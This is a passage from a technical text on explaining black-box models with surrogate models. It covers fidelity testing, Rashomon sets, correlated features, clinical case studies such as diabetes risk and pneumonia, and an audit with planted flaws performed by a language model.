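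How much a failed search should lower suspicion of a rule depends on how often the method finds rules that do exist. Suppose the investigator initially sees a 20% chance that the original follows a particular rule. If the method would find the rule 40% of the time, a failed search lowers that chance to 13%. If it would find the rule 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 2%. The investigator can estimate this detection rate by training copies of the original to follow known rules and counting how many the method recovers. The test prompts should resemble the ones under investigation, because the rate on ordinary text may be much higher.

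A mechanism found in the replacement model also needs to be checked in the original. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) say in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the strongest claims about a feature require changing it and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list the fidelity of proxies as an open problem in the field.

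### Sparse networks that predict failures

OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried a different kind of replacement in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the connection weights to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. The part of the network needed for a simple task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary, dense network that predicted text equally well.

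To explain an existing dense network, Gao and colleagues train a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate internal values between the two at every layer. They also train mixed runs, which pass partly through each network, to match the dense network's answers. In one test, they found a value in the sparse network that tracked whether a piece of text had opened with a single or a double quotation mark. They changed it from double to single and carried the change across the bridge. The dense network then became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. In a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, the effect was weaker. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

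Gao and colleagues correctly predicted how one of their sparse networks, trained without a bridge, would behave on unfamiliar inputs. The network had to close a Python list with one bracket if the list was flat and two if it was nested. By tracing the connections, they found that the network averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough.

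In an invented example, a flat list with one open bracket in 10 tokens has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1, and the network should mistakenly close it with one bracket. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the network close a flat list with two. The real network made both mistakes, and dense networks of similar ability also failed on long lists.

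A tree fitted to the network's answers on short lists could have matched all of them without revealing either weakness. Gao and colleagues could predict the failures because they knew how the network computed its answers. However, they interpreted only three tasks by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested descriptions of single weights on text held back from the analysis. Readable descriptions passed this test for as many as 20–30% of the influential nonzero weights in sparse models, compared with 0–3% in dense ones.

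### A test procedure

An analyst who has only a decision tree and query access to the black box can still test the tree on unfamiliar inputs with little effort, without waiting to learn which patients return.

The first step is to hold out whole kinds of input. The analyst removes one ward's records, fits the tree to the rest, measures the match on the missing ward, and repeats this for every ward. The same can be done with the oldest patients or the most recent year, which resembles Friedman and colleagues' test on deeper nesting. The results might look like this:

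| Records held out | Match with the network |
|---|---|
| A random tenth of the archive | 95% |
| One ward at a time, average of 12 | 91% |
| Maternity, the worst of the 12 | 74% |
| All patients over 90 | 83% |

If the hospital opens a thirteenth ward, 91% is a better forecast of its match than 95%. If the new ward is like a random draw from the same range of wards, its match has about a 1 in 13 chance of being lower than maternity's. The table can't be used to forecast the match for a children's ward in a hospital that has only treated adults, because that ward is outside the range. The analyst then fits the final tree to all the wards but keeps these figures as the estimate for new ones.

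Next, the analyst changes one item in each real record, then five, then twenty, and notes how quickly the match between the surrogate and the black box falls. Setting single items beyond the range in the archive, such as an age of 104 or 30 medicines, is also useful, provided the records stay medically possible.

Random changes may miss the worst cases, so the analyst should also search for disagreements. For each leaf of the tree, a program can start from a record in that leaf and repeatedly make the change that moves the network's score furthest from the leaf's answer while keeping the record in the leaf. If the program finds a plausible patient on whom the two models disagree, a doctor can judge whether the network's answer or the tree's is unreasonable. If it finds none, the leaf may still contain a disagreement, because the program may have stopped too early.

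Finally, the analyst should write down where the tree has passed these tests. For the hospital, the analyst might write, "We checked the tree on adults aged 18 to 97, on up to 15 medicines, in 12 wards, with records from 2023 to 2025. It matched the black box at least 90% of the time in every ward except maternity. We did not check it on children or on patients transferred from abroad." A program can compare each new patient with this statement and withhold the tree's explanation for anyone the statement doesn't cover.

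Limits on single items are not enough, because a 25-year-old on 14 medicines is within the ranges for age and number of medicines but may resemble nobody in the archive. The program can also require a minimum number of similar records, say 50, before it displays a rule. If the hospital retrains the network, the analyst has to repeat the tests, because the old figures describe a different f.

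## Checking whether other surrogates fit equally well

Even if the hospital's tree passes all of these tests, a second tree that splits on a different item might pass them too. The analyst then couldn't tell from the scores which tree uses the item that the network responds to.

### Two items that always agree

Suppose every patient with asthma in an archive has an inhaler prescription and nobody else has one. The network lowers the score of patients with asthma and ignores the prescription. Two trees are identical except that one splits on asthma and the other on the prescription. They make the same prediction for every record, so they have the same fidelity by any measure and on a test set of any size.

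To a doctor, "asthma: low risk" in the first tree would look like the fault in the pneumonia models, but "inhaler: low risk" in the second would look reasonable, because treated patients often do better. A developer who relied on the second tree might remove prescriptions from the network's inputs, which would change nothing. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) showed that surrogates chosen to look acceptable can hide a model's use of objectionable features from reviewers.

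Items in real records seldom agree perfectly. If each of two yes-or-no items is true for a share p of patients, and their correlation is ρ, they differ for a share

$$\delta=2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

of patients. Naming the wrong item lowers fidelity by at most δ, and by exactly δ if the right item decides f's answer for everyone:

| Share of patients with each item | Correlation 0.99 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.5 |
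|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 0.18% | 1.8% | 9% |
| 3% | 0.06% | 0.6% | 2.9% |

For a rare condition, the loss is tiny even at modest correlations. If 3% of patients have the condition and the correlation is 0.99, more than half of 1,000-record test sets would contain no patient on whom the two trees differ.

When a tree's size is limited, the best-fitting tree can use an item that the network doesn't. Suppose the network lowers the score for asthma (3% of patients) and for chronic lung disease (another 4%), and the tree has room for one more question. Inhalers go to 95% of both groups and to 0.5% of everyone else. A question about asthma misses the 4% with lung disease, but a question about inhalers gives the wrong answer for only 0.8% of patients. The best small tree therefore uses inhalers, although the network never does, and collecting more data would only make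 the fitting procedure choose them more reliably.

### How much trees vary between runs

An analyst can get a first idea of how many trees fit equally well by repeating the whole fitting procedure with fresh samples. Bastani and colleagues did this ten times for their diabetes forest. For each pair of trees, they counted the share of corresponding nodes that had the same item and the same threshold:

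| Samples per split | Their method | Born-again trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The measure is strict, since a slightly different threshold counts as a mismatch, and a different question near the top usually changes everything below it. But even with ten times as many samples, a third of the nodes differed between two runs on the same forest. A doctor who objected to one rule in the first tree might not have found it in the second.

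More samples help only when one question is truly better than the alternatives. Bastani and colleagues' theorem excludes exact ties, which they call very unlikely in practice, but two items that always agree tie exactly. Something arbitrary, such as their order in the file, may then decide which one the tree uses.

*Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) builds a stability test into the fitting. At each node, the algorithm compares the best split with every rival and estimates the probability that the rival would score better on a fresh sample. It adds up these probabilities and, if the total is too high, generates more inputs. If the probability for one rival is 30% after 1,000 inputs, reducing it to 5% takes about 9,800 in total.

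They then fitted trees repeatedly to one random forest with five inputs. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of cases whether the algorithm could draw up to 10,000, 100,000 or a million samples per node. But all 100 runs produced the same tree structure only at the highest limit. An analyst who checked only fidelity would have stopped at 10,000 and not seen that the structure depended partly on chance. On real data from an 88-question depression survey, with up to 500,000 samples per split, 86 of 100 runs gave the same structure.

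*$\phi$-Table* (2025) found a similar separation between fidelity and stability for surrogates that are weighted sums. On two engineering datasets, the weights were stable although fidelity was only moderate. On California house prices, fidelity was also moderate, but the weights were the least stable. The paper recommends reporting fidelity and stability together. A stable surrogate can still name the wrong item, as the inhaler example shows.

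### Collecting all the good surrogates

Repeated runs reveal only the trees that one algorithm happens to reach. A more thorough approach is to list every surrogate that is nearly as good as the best. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, call such a collection a Rashomon set, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give four different accounts of one murder. For trees, one can define it as

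$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon=\Big\{g\in\mathcal{G}:\ \mathrm{Obj}(g)\le(1+\varepsilon)\min_{g'\in\mathcal{G}}\mathrm{Obj}(g')\Big\}$$

where Obj counts the cases on which g disagrees with f and adds a penalty γ for each leaf. Suppose the best tree has 40 mismatches and eight leaves, and γ is 5. Its total is 80, so with ε = 0.05 the set contains every tree with a total of 84 or less. One of these might have 49 mismatches and seven leaves.

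Listing all the trees that fit equally well is hard because even 20 yes-or-no items allow about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees of depth four. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and Chen, 2022) gave the first method for finding the complete set. The method needs yes-or-no items, so an analyst first has to reduce an item such as age to a few cut-offs. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction and found that coarse cut-offs can leave out many good trees and even important items.

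Most work on Rashomon sets concerns models of real outcomes. On a dataset of loan applicants, Rudin and colleagues compared models that were each correct about 72–73% of the time. Scrambling one credit-risk item raised a boosted-tree model's error measure by 18% but a logistic regression's by only 2%. They attribute large Rashomon sets partly to randomness in the outcomes. The outputs of a fixed f have no such randomness, so the Rashomon set of its surrogates may be smaller. It can still be large if the surrogates are simple, because a tree with three questions has to leave out most of what the network does, and there may be many equally good choices of what to leave out.

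Hoffman had described human black boxes with weighted sums. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, described them with Rashomon sets. They took 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, and collected the near-best small trees for each magistrate. One magistrate had 1,188 such trees and another had 40. Averaging over the trees, they found that age, earlier warrants and certain types of charge were generally important, while the other important items differed a lot from one magistrate to the next.

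Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions contradicted every tree in the set. Manchanda and colleagues read the files for a sample of these cases and traced every case to form errors, charges outside the county, or details that came up at the hearing but were missing from the data. A network's only input is the record, so missing details can't explain a case that every near-best tree gets wrong. Such a case more likely involves a rule that trees of that size can't express or have no room for.

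The analyst counts how many trees in the set contain each item. Suppose 400 trees are nearly as good as the best. All 400 use recent stays and medicines, and 310 use age. Inhalers appear in 230 trees and asthma in the other 170. The analyst can report that every good surrogate depends on recent stays and medicines, and should mark age as uncertain. A report limited to items shared by all the trees would omit asthma and inhalers, although every tree contains one or the other. The analyst should therefore group items that replace each other and report that the network seems to respond to "asthma or something closely tied to it".

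*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) found a pair like this among near-best sparse models, where two correlated features with similar importance replaced each other. Finding such pairs may not require a complete list of near-best models. In *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025), the importance ranking from the best 100 trees was close to the ranking from the best 10,000 on 17 datasets, while the ranking from the single best tree was close on only five.

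A pattern shared by all the trees may still be specific to trees. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compared a set of trees with a set that also included neural networks and other models. Most of the trees gave one variable about prior offences either almost none of the importance or almost all of it, while most models in the mixed set fell in between. An analyst who has time should therefore repeat the count with a second type of model, such as additive models.

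### The Dead Salmons argument

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this problem underlies many failures in explaining neural networks. The title comes from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had deliberately tested many regions without correcting for chance findings. The paper reports similar results for language models with random weights. A simple classifier trained on such a model's internal values could predict better than chance whether a film review was positive.

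Correcting for chance removes some of these errors, but the paper regards non-identifiability as the deeper problem, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. It treats every explanation as a surrogate that has to answer a set of questions about f. An explanation e has the expected error

$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(q(f),S_e(q))\big]$$

where μ is the distribution of questions, q(f) is the true answer, S_e(q) is the answer the surrogate gives, and D is the difference between them. This extends the query distribution Q, because a question can also be "what would f do if someone changed this part?" The evidence identifies an explanation only if a single e has the lowest error.

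A small example in the paper has an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal parts, A and B, that each copy it. The output is 1 if either part is 1. To test the explanation "only A matters", one sets B to 0 and checks that the output still equals X. It does, but "only B matters" also passes when A is set to 0 instead. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simplest one doesn't help. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the output 1, which "only B matters" fails to predict. Setting B to 1 while X is 0 rules out "only A matters" in the same way.

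Under the proposed statistical remedy, researchers would state which questions an explanation is meant to answer, report its remaining error and uncertainty, and present all the explanations that fit instead of picking one. They would also run the same method on randomised networks. With B such networks, the p-value is one plus the number that score at least as well as the real network, divided by B + 1, so 20 networks are enough to get below 0.05 if none of them scores as well. In the film-review test, every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the randomised models.

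For an analyst using a decision tree, the most important advice is to report every explanation that fits. The comparison with random networks shows whether training produced a pattern, but it doesn't test whether the tree is accurate, because a tree that matches an untrained network on held-out inputs still describes that network correctly.

The paper also answers several objections. One is that a network runs one particular algorithm, so there must be one true explanation. The paper's answer is that anyone who believes this still needs evidence that singles out that algorithm. Another objection is that better methods will fix the failures, and the answer is that many of the fixes so far have been statistical. Later work supports the main argument but suggests it has limits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts that explanations need not be unique and studies the problems this causes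 when a company files one with a regulator. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in real language models. Alternative explanations were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and became less common as confidence rose.

### Changing the input to f

The analyst can often settle the matter by deleting the suspect item and running f again, as in the test of whether the tree and the network give the same answers for the same reasons. For asthma and inhalers, there are four records to try for each patient who has both. The table gives the network's rating under four possible rules, for a patient who would otherwise be high risk:

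| Record | Only asthma counts | Only the inhaler counts | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | low | low | low | low |
| Asthma deleted | high | low | low | high |
| Inhaler deleted | low | high | low | high |
| Both deleted | high | high | high | high |

The archive contains only patients like those in the first and last rows, where all four rules agree. The rules differ only in the middle rows. If either item is enough for the network, deleting only asthma would leave its output unchanged and wrongly suggest that it doesn't use asthma.

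The middle rows are also unrealistic, because nobody in the archive has one item without the other. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) objected to measuring importance by shuffling correlated items, since this forces a model to make predictions far from its training data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention shuffled datasets that contain retired children. They compare ways of changing an item j, using an index that one can write as

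$$\tau_j=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X'_j,X_{-j})-f(X))^2\big]$$

where X is a record, X₋ⱼ is the rest of it, and X′ⱼ is a new value for the item. If the analyst draws the new value freely, the index is zero only when f ignores the item. If the analyst draws it from patients with the same values on everything else, the records stay realistic, but the index then measures only the information that no other item contains. For two items that always agree, it is zero for both, even though the network uses one. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) likewise warns that realistic shuffling can greatly understate the importance of highly correlated items.

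Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that whether an explanation method should respect correlations between inputs depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. A method that respected correlations also gave credit to body mass index, which the model never received. That may be useful for studying disease, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what the model uses. In a second experiment, on loans, changing the items ranked highest by a method that ignored correlations lowered applicants' predicted risk of default far more than changing those ranked highest by the method that respected them.

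An analyst looking for faults in f should therefore begin with free changes. If changing the item never moves the score, the item has no effect on f's score for the records tested. If the score does move, the strangeness of the changed record might be the cause. The two middle rows provide a partial check, because neither appears in the archive. If deleting asthma raises the score by 0.2 and deleting the inhaler leaves it unchanged, strangeness alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

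The result matters for patients only if such records could occur. A retired child will never arrive at the hospital, so a strange score for one does no harm. But a patient with asthma and no inhaler could arrive, for instance if doctors start prescribing tablets instead. A network that relies on asthma would still lower that patient's score, while one that relies on the inhaler prescription would not.

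## Reading the surrogate for faults in the objective

Once the analyst knows which items the network responds to, someone has to decide whether it should respond to them. The analyst can seldom do this alone. A rule that looks odd to a programmer may be ordinary medicine, and one that looks ordinary may come from the way one ward fills in its forms. The reading therefore takes an analyst and someone who knows the field, and it goes in rounds:

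1. The analyst turns each path through the tree into a sentence about a group of patients, leaving out the tree's answer. The expert says whether that group should be at higher or lower risk than average, and only then sees the answer.
2. The expert marks rules that are surprising, rules that can't reflect a cause, and rules that would be objectionable even if they were accurate.
3. The analyst checks each marked rule on f, by changing the item in question and running f again.
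4. The analyst checks whether the same pattern holds in real outcomes, using records that played no part in training f.
5. The two agree on a change, retrain f, fit a new surrogate and start again.

The third and fourth steps show where a fault comes from. If f doesn't follow the rule, the surrogate introduced the rule and f doesn't need fixing. If f follows the rule but real outcomes don't, f has learned noise, and more data or a simpler model may fix this. If both f and real outcomes follow the rule, f has learned what its objective rewards. If the rule is still objectionable, that is evidence that the objective omits something, and more data of the same kind won't help.

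The right change depends on what the reader found:

| Finding | Change | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The target counts the wrong thing | New label | Count deaths at home as well as returns |
| The score should never move in a certain direction | Constraint on training | Adding asthma must not lower the score |
| An item is unknown when the hospital makes the decision | Different feature set | Drop a billing code that staff enter weeks later |
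| The rule is harmless now but could become harmful | Test before each release | Compare scores with outcomes in every ward |

### The diabetes case

The best worked example is a random forest for diabetes risk, which Bastani and colleagues approximated in 2017 with a 31-node decision tree. One branch of the tree covered patients over 50 with high cholesterol, both known risk factors. The next split on that branch checked for dermatophytosis of the nail, a fungal infection, and the splits below it checked for other diagnoses. The tree classified patients with any of these diagnoses as low risk and those with none as high risk.

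A physician told Bastani and colleagues that the diagnoses have no known relationship with diabetes risk. After examining the tree, the physician suggested that patients with one of these diagnoses had probably seen a doctor at least once in the past year, and that the doctor may have recommended ways to prevent diabetes. Patients who had not seen a doctor may not have realised they were at risk.

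The pattern was statistically significant in both the forest and the data. Bastani and colleagues then tested the physician's explanation. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no previous visit had a significantly higher risk of diabetes than those with a single visit, although one would expect people who go to the doctor to be sicker. A second tree, for a forest trained on another healthcare provider's patients, had a similar branch that began with chest pain. Chest pain and a nail infection are both reasons to see a doctor, which fits the explanation.

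The comparison of visits doesn't establish the cause. A patient with no previous visits may have come in because of diabetes symptoms. An analyst could investigate further by taking patients with one visit and similar weight and blood sugar, and comparing those who received preventive treatment with those who didn't.

If the physician was right, the objective had left out preventive care, much as the pneumonia models' objective had left out treatment. A clinic deciding whom to help needs to know who would develop diabetes without help. Suppose two patients each have a 30% risk without preventive care and a 15% risk with it. The first sees a doctor, and such patients get preventive care 80% of the time, compared with 10% for patients like the second. A perfectly accurate model would give the first patient a risk of 18% and the second 28.5%, although both would benefit equally from preventive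 care. Bastani and colleagues warn that many patients in this branch particularly need preventive care, and that using the classifier would in effect withdraw it from them.

Standard importance scores had missed the pattern. A relative influence score gives each item a single number for its contribution to the whole forest, and none of the diagnoses in this branch was among the top 40. A single number can hide an effect that changes direction between groups, as in these invented figures for abdominal pain:

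| Patients | High risk, with abdominal pain | High risk, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50 with high cholesterol | 16 of 40 (40%) | 96 of 160 (60%) |
| Everyone else | 24 of 160 (15%) | 64 of 640 (10%) |
| All | 40 of 200 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |

In the real data, the correlation between abdominal pain and high risk was 0.008 across all patients and −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol.

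Deleting nail infections from the records would not repair this forest, because it would use the other diagnoses as signs of a doctor's visit instead. A better repair is to give the model the number of visits and any preventive treatment as separate inputs, and set them to the same values for everyone when ranking patients by need. Bastani and colleagues describe no repair, and their forest predicted diabetes too poorly for any clinic to rely on. The case is therefore evidence that reading a tree can uncover an omission, but the benefit of fixing it remains untested.

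Other rules in the same study were harder to judge. Among patients under 48 with high cholesterol, the classifier gave younger patients a higher risk. The rule is sound if high cholesterol is a stronger warning sign in younger people, but it has the same fault if it arises because doctors press older patients harder to take preventive measures. Bastani and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. A reader should record such a rule as an open question, because approving it would stop anyone from looking further.

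Some differences between the two providers' trees came from record-keeping. At the first provider, 30% of patients had the code for unspecified high cholesterol and 2% had the code for a mixed form. At the second, the shares were 18% and 19%. A reader might mistake this difference in how doctors filled in records for a medical difference.

### A leaked outcome and a gender gap

Bastani and colleagues describe two shorter cases in a companion paper. The first uses a breast cancer dataset that records whether the cancer returned within 24 months and how long it took to return. They trained random forests to predict whether it returned and deliberately left the time to recurrence among the inputs, though no doctor could know it when making the prediction. They then extracted a seven-node tree from each of ten forests, trained on different random splits of the data. The leaked variable appeared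 in all ten trees and was at the top of six.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this mistake, because the test records contain the leaked item too. A reader can notice it in a tree without medical insight, but must know what each column means and when someone fills it in. Bastani and colleagues knew about the leak beforehand, so the experiment shows that the trees exposed it, but not how often an unprepared reader would recognize it as a mistake.

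The second case concerns forests that predict students' grades on a scale of 20 points. In seven of ten extracted trees, gender appeared at the fourth or fifth level, below grades in other classes and past failures. Bastani and colleagues measured how much each forest's predictions depended on gender by

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid\text{male}]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid\text{female}]$$

For the seven forests whose trees included gender, Δ averaged 0.49 points (range 0.31 to 0.70). For the other three, it averaged 0.25 (range 0.11 to 0.32). The trees therefore included gender when the dependence was fairly large, but a tree could omit gender even when its forest depended on it.

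A tree can also show which students the gap affects. If a share P of students reach the question about gender, and the average predictions on its two sides differ by Δ_N, those students account for PΔ_N/Δ of the overall gap Δ. In the tree with the largest difference, 0.77 points, 39.1% of students reached the question, and they accounted for about two thirds of the overall gap. In five of the seven trees, the affected students were those with low grades, the 27% who had scored under 8.5 in another class.

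Male and female students may differ in other ways, so the analyst should also switch the gender in each record and run f again. Whether the gap is a fault depends on how the predictions are used. A school that offers tutoring to students with low predicted grades would offer more of it to girls, but a school that uses the same predictions to choose students for an advanced class would turn more girls away. The training objective rewards accurate predictions regardless of how they are used. Bastani and colleagues suggest training a better model specifically for the affected group.

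### Repairing the model and reading it again

The quickest repair is to edit the faulty rule. *Interpretability, Then What? (2022)* does this with a pneumonia model that adds up one curve per input. The researchers removed the effect of asthma, so that patients with asthma received an average risk, and smoothed out a sudden rise in risk between ages 81 and 87. They call the first edit conservative because asthma arguably should raise the risk, and they say that finding the true effect of age would take further causal analysis.

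*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites? (2023)* objects to this kind of patch. It argues that the pneumonia model predicted something other than what its users wanted to know, and that changing the weight for asthma didn't fix this. The objection seems right about the cause. Every other item in the model also reflects the treatment patients received, so an edit corrects only the items a reader noticed. But the ideal label is what would have happened to each patient at home, and that label doesn't exist for patients who were admitted. An edit or a constraint may be the best available repair until someone collects better data, and the analyst should record that the users' original question is still unanswered.

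A repair can also create a new fault. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that warns of dangerous falls in blood pressure or oxygen in intensive care. The team extracted 3,198 rules from a random forest and used a statistical method to cut them to 389. Three experts scored each rule for plausibility, and the team dropped rules that had both the lowest expert score and poor accuracy. A panel of 15 experts revised the conditions of the remaining 180 rules, and the team then set new thresholds.

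On patients from another hospital, the revised rules had an F1 score of 0.53, compared with 0.48 for the original forest at its best-tuned threshold. However, their median warning came 20 minutes before the event, while the forest's came 40 minutes before. F1 measures whether a warning came in the three hours before an event but not how early it came, so a team that looked only at F1 would have missed this delay. The revised rules also averaged 8.9 conditions each, which is a lot to read at a bedside.

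After retraining, the analyst has to fit a new surrogate and the expert has to read all of it again, because a model that can no longer use one input may rely on another. They can reasonably stop when a full reading turns up no new fault that the checks confirm. They should keep running the tests from earlier rounds, and the final check must use records that nobody looked at in any round.

### A blinded audit with planted flaws

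In the diabetes case, nobody knew how many other faults the physician had missed. Liu and Yang avoided this problem in their audit of November 2026 by planting flaws themselves. They used data from the International Stroke Trial, with 25 items per patient, and trained four kinds of model to predict each of two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. From each of these eight clean models they made three flawed copies:

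- In one copy, they lowered the predicted log-odds by 1 for a subgroup of 6–13% of patients, which turns a risk of 50% into 27%.
- In another, they reversed the effect of an established risk factor, such as drowsiness.
- In the third, they added an abrupt step of 1 in log-odds at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

The language model GPT-6 Astra then audited each of the 32 models three times, using only queries. The prompt asked for a surrogate and a list of problems. It named the three kinds of problem but didn't mention that anyone had planted flaws. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before the first run, and a program applied them.

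GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and its surrogates matched the models closely, with a mean R-squared of 0.976. All three failures were on one model, a logistic regression in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder. That effect was originally 0.29 in log-odds, the smallest of those they reversed, and the others ranged from 0.44 to 1.75. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the evidence amounts to 23 successes in 24, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24, but it used a list of established risk factors that GPT-6 Astra did not get.

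False alarms were the main weakness. GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems, of which the program could check 1,089:

| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present in the model, but smaller than the check required | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

The length of a list did not show whether a model was flawed, because runs on clean models listed 17.3 problems on average and runs on flawed ones listed 10.0. The order was more useful, since the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also listed at least one problem, and in 11 of them the first problem listed was not in the model. Liu and Yang recommend that a program check each report on the model before a person reads it.

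Liu and Yang also tested whether unexpected relationships in a model hold in real patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 of them in the clean models, and 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of items. When they first discarded relationships that failed a check on the training data, 33% of the rest held. Most of the unexpected relationships in these models were therefore probably noise, so an analyst who doesn't check them against real outcomes may rewrite an objective to fix a fault that isn't in it.

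The audit is also limited as evidence about incomplete objectives, because Liu and Yang added the flaws to the models' outputs and left the patient data unchanged. Comparing predictions with real outcomes could therefore also have exposed those flaws, but it would not have exposed the diabetes pattern, which was present in the outcomes too. The reversed risk factors are the closest match to that pattern, because the auditor has to know which direction is right. GPT-6 Astra found seven of the eight, but its prompt included a list of the kinds of problem to look for, and an analyst looking for an unknown omission has no such list.

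The audit's surrogates have a median of 128 terms, about 25 of which are products of two items, so a person would struggle to read them. An item's effect may be spread over several terms, so a reader can't judge any term separately. Plotting the combined effect of each item would reduce the task to 25 curves and about 25 products, which a doctor might get through in an afternoon. Liu and Yang say that such a surrogate is a description one can test, but that a clinician could not read it at a glance. They did not have anyone read the surrogates, so it is unknown whether a doctor would have spotted the planted flaws in them.

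### What the reader contributes

The best record of people reading a whole model comes from a hospital in Münster. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes the inspection of a model that predicts which patients will have to return to intensive care. The model was itself readable, so they needed no surrogate. Two senior physicians and the model's developer agreed on four kinds of problem in advance, then went through 85 risk curves in four hours, about three minutes per curve. They found problems in 33 curves and removed 18. The model's AUC on later patients was 0.646 before the inspection and 0.680 after it, so the removals did not make its predictions worse.

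Five of the removed curves concerned a blood-clotting test. The team noticed that the hospital had changed how it measured clotting in 2019, so the curves described a procedure no longer in use. An outsider could have seen the numbers shift without knowing why. But the physicians could not interpret any of the five curves that combined two items, which suggests that surrogates with 25 products would be hard to interpret. They also marked no curve as reflecting unequal care. There may have been no such curves, or curves about blood values may be a poor place to look for unequal care.

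The team noticed that its members tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence, and that the harder a curve was to interpret, the more they trusted the model to have found something real. Both habits make a fault more likely to be left in place. The physician also explained the diabetes branch after the fact, but the comparison of visits that followed made the explanation credible.

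Asking for the expert's judgment before revealing the model's answer makes such explanations harder to invent. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, surveyed 25 clinicians about 46 rules from a model that predicts when a child can come off a ventilator. The survey described the patients covered by each rule and asked whether their chances were better or worse than average. The clinicians needed less than 30 seconds per rule. The researchers then ranked the rules by the model's estimate and by the clinicians' average answer, and scored the disagreement as

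$$\frac{\text{model's rank}-\text{clinicians' rank}}{\text{standard deviation of the clinicians' answers}}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation moves a rule up the list when the clinicians agree with each other and disagree with the model. An analyst with a long surrogate can use this score to decide which rules to investigate first.

Dropping the three most disputed rules raised the AUC at a second children's hospital from 0.791 to 0.799, a gain that Digitale and colleagues consider too small to matter clinically. They also suspect that the clinicians were wrong about the most disputed rule. It covered children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours, and the clinicians may have assumed that these children were ready to come off it, when most had only just started treatment. An expert's disagreement with a rule is therefore a reason to run the checks on f and the data, but it can't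 replace those checks.

A fault that looks plausible is more dangerous, because nobody disputes it. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then fitted three surrogates to it. They showed 41 law students either the model itself or one of the surrogates, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
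|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and relevant criminal history | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with the criminal history only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are large. The students knew what to object to and objected whenever they saw it. Their written reasons were mostly about whether race and gender appeared, and warning them that the explanations were only correlational did not keep them from being misled.

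An explanation's visual design can have a similar effect. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, ran studies with 818 non-experts, using charts that explain single decisions. Clearer charts of biased models made people notice more bias and trust the models less. Designs that made people notice less bias raised their trust, even though the models were just as biased.

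Readers do better when they can ask for a different surrogate. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more law students explore the bail model, for example by requesting separate rules for each race and gender, and only one trusted it. In the hospital, the expert should therefore list the items that ought not to matter before reading any surrogate, and the analyst should fit an extra tree for each item that splits on it first. If the rules below the split differ between the two groups, the expert can question a difference that the best-fitting tree may have left out.

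## Applying surrogates to language models and reward models

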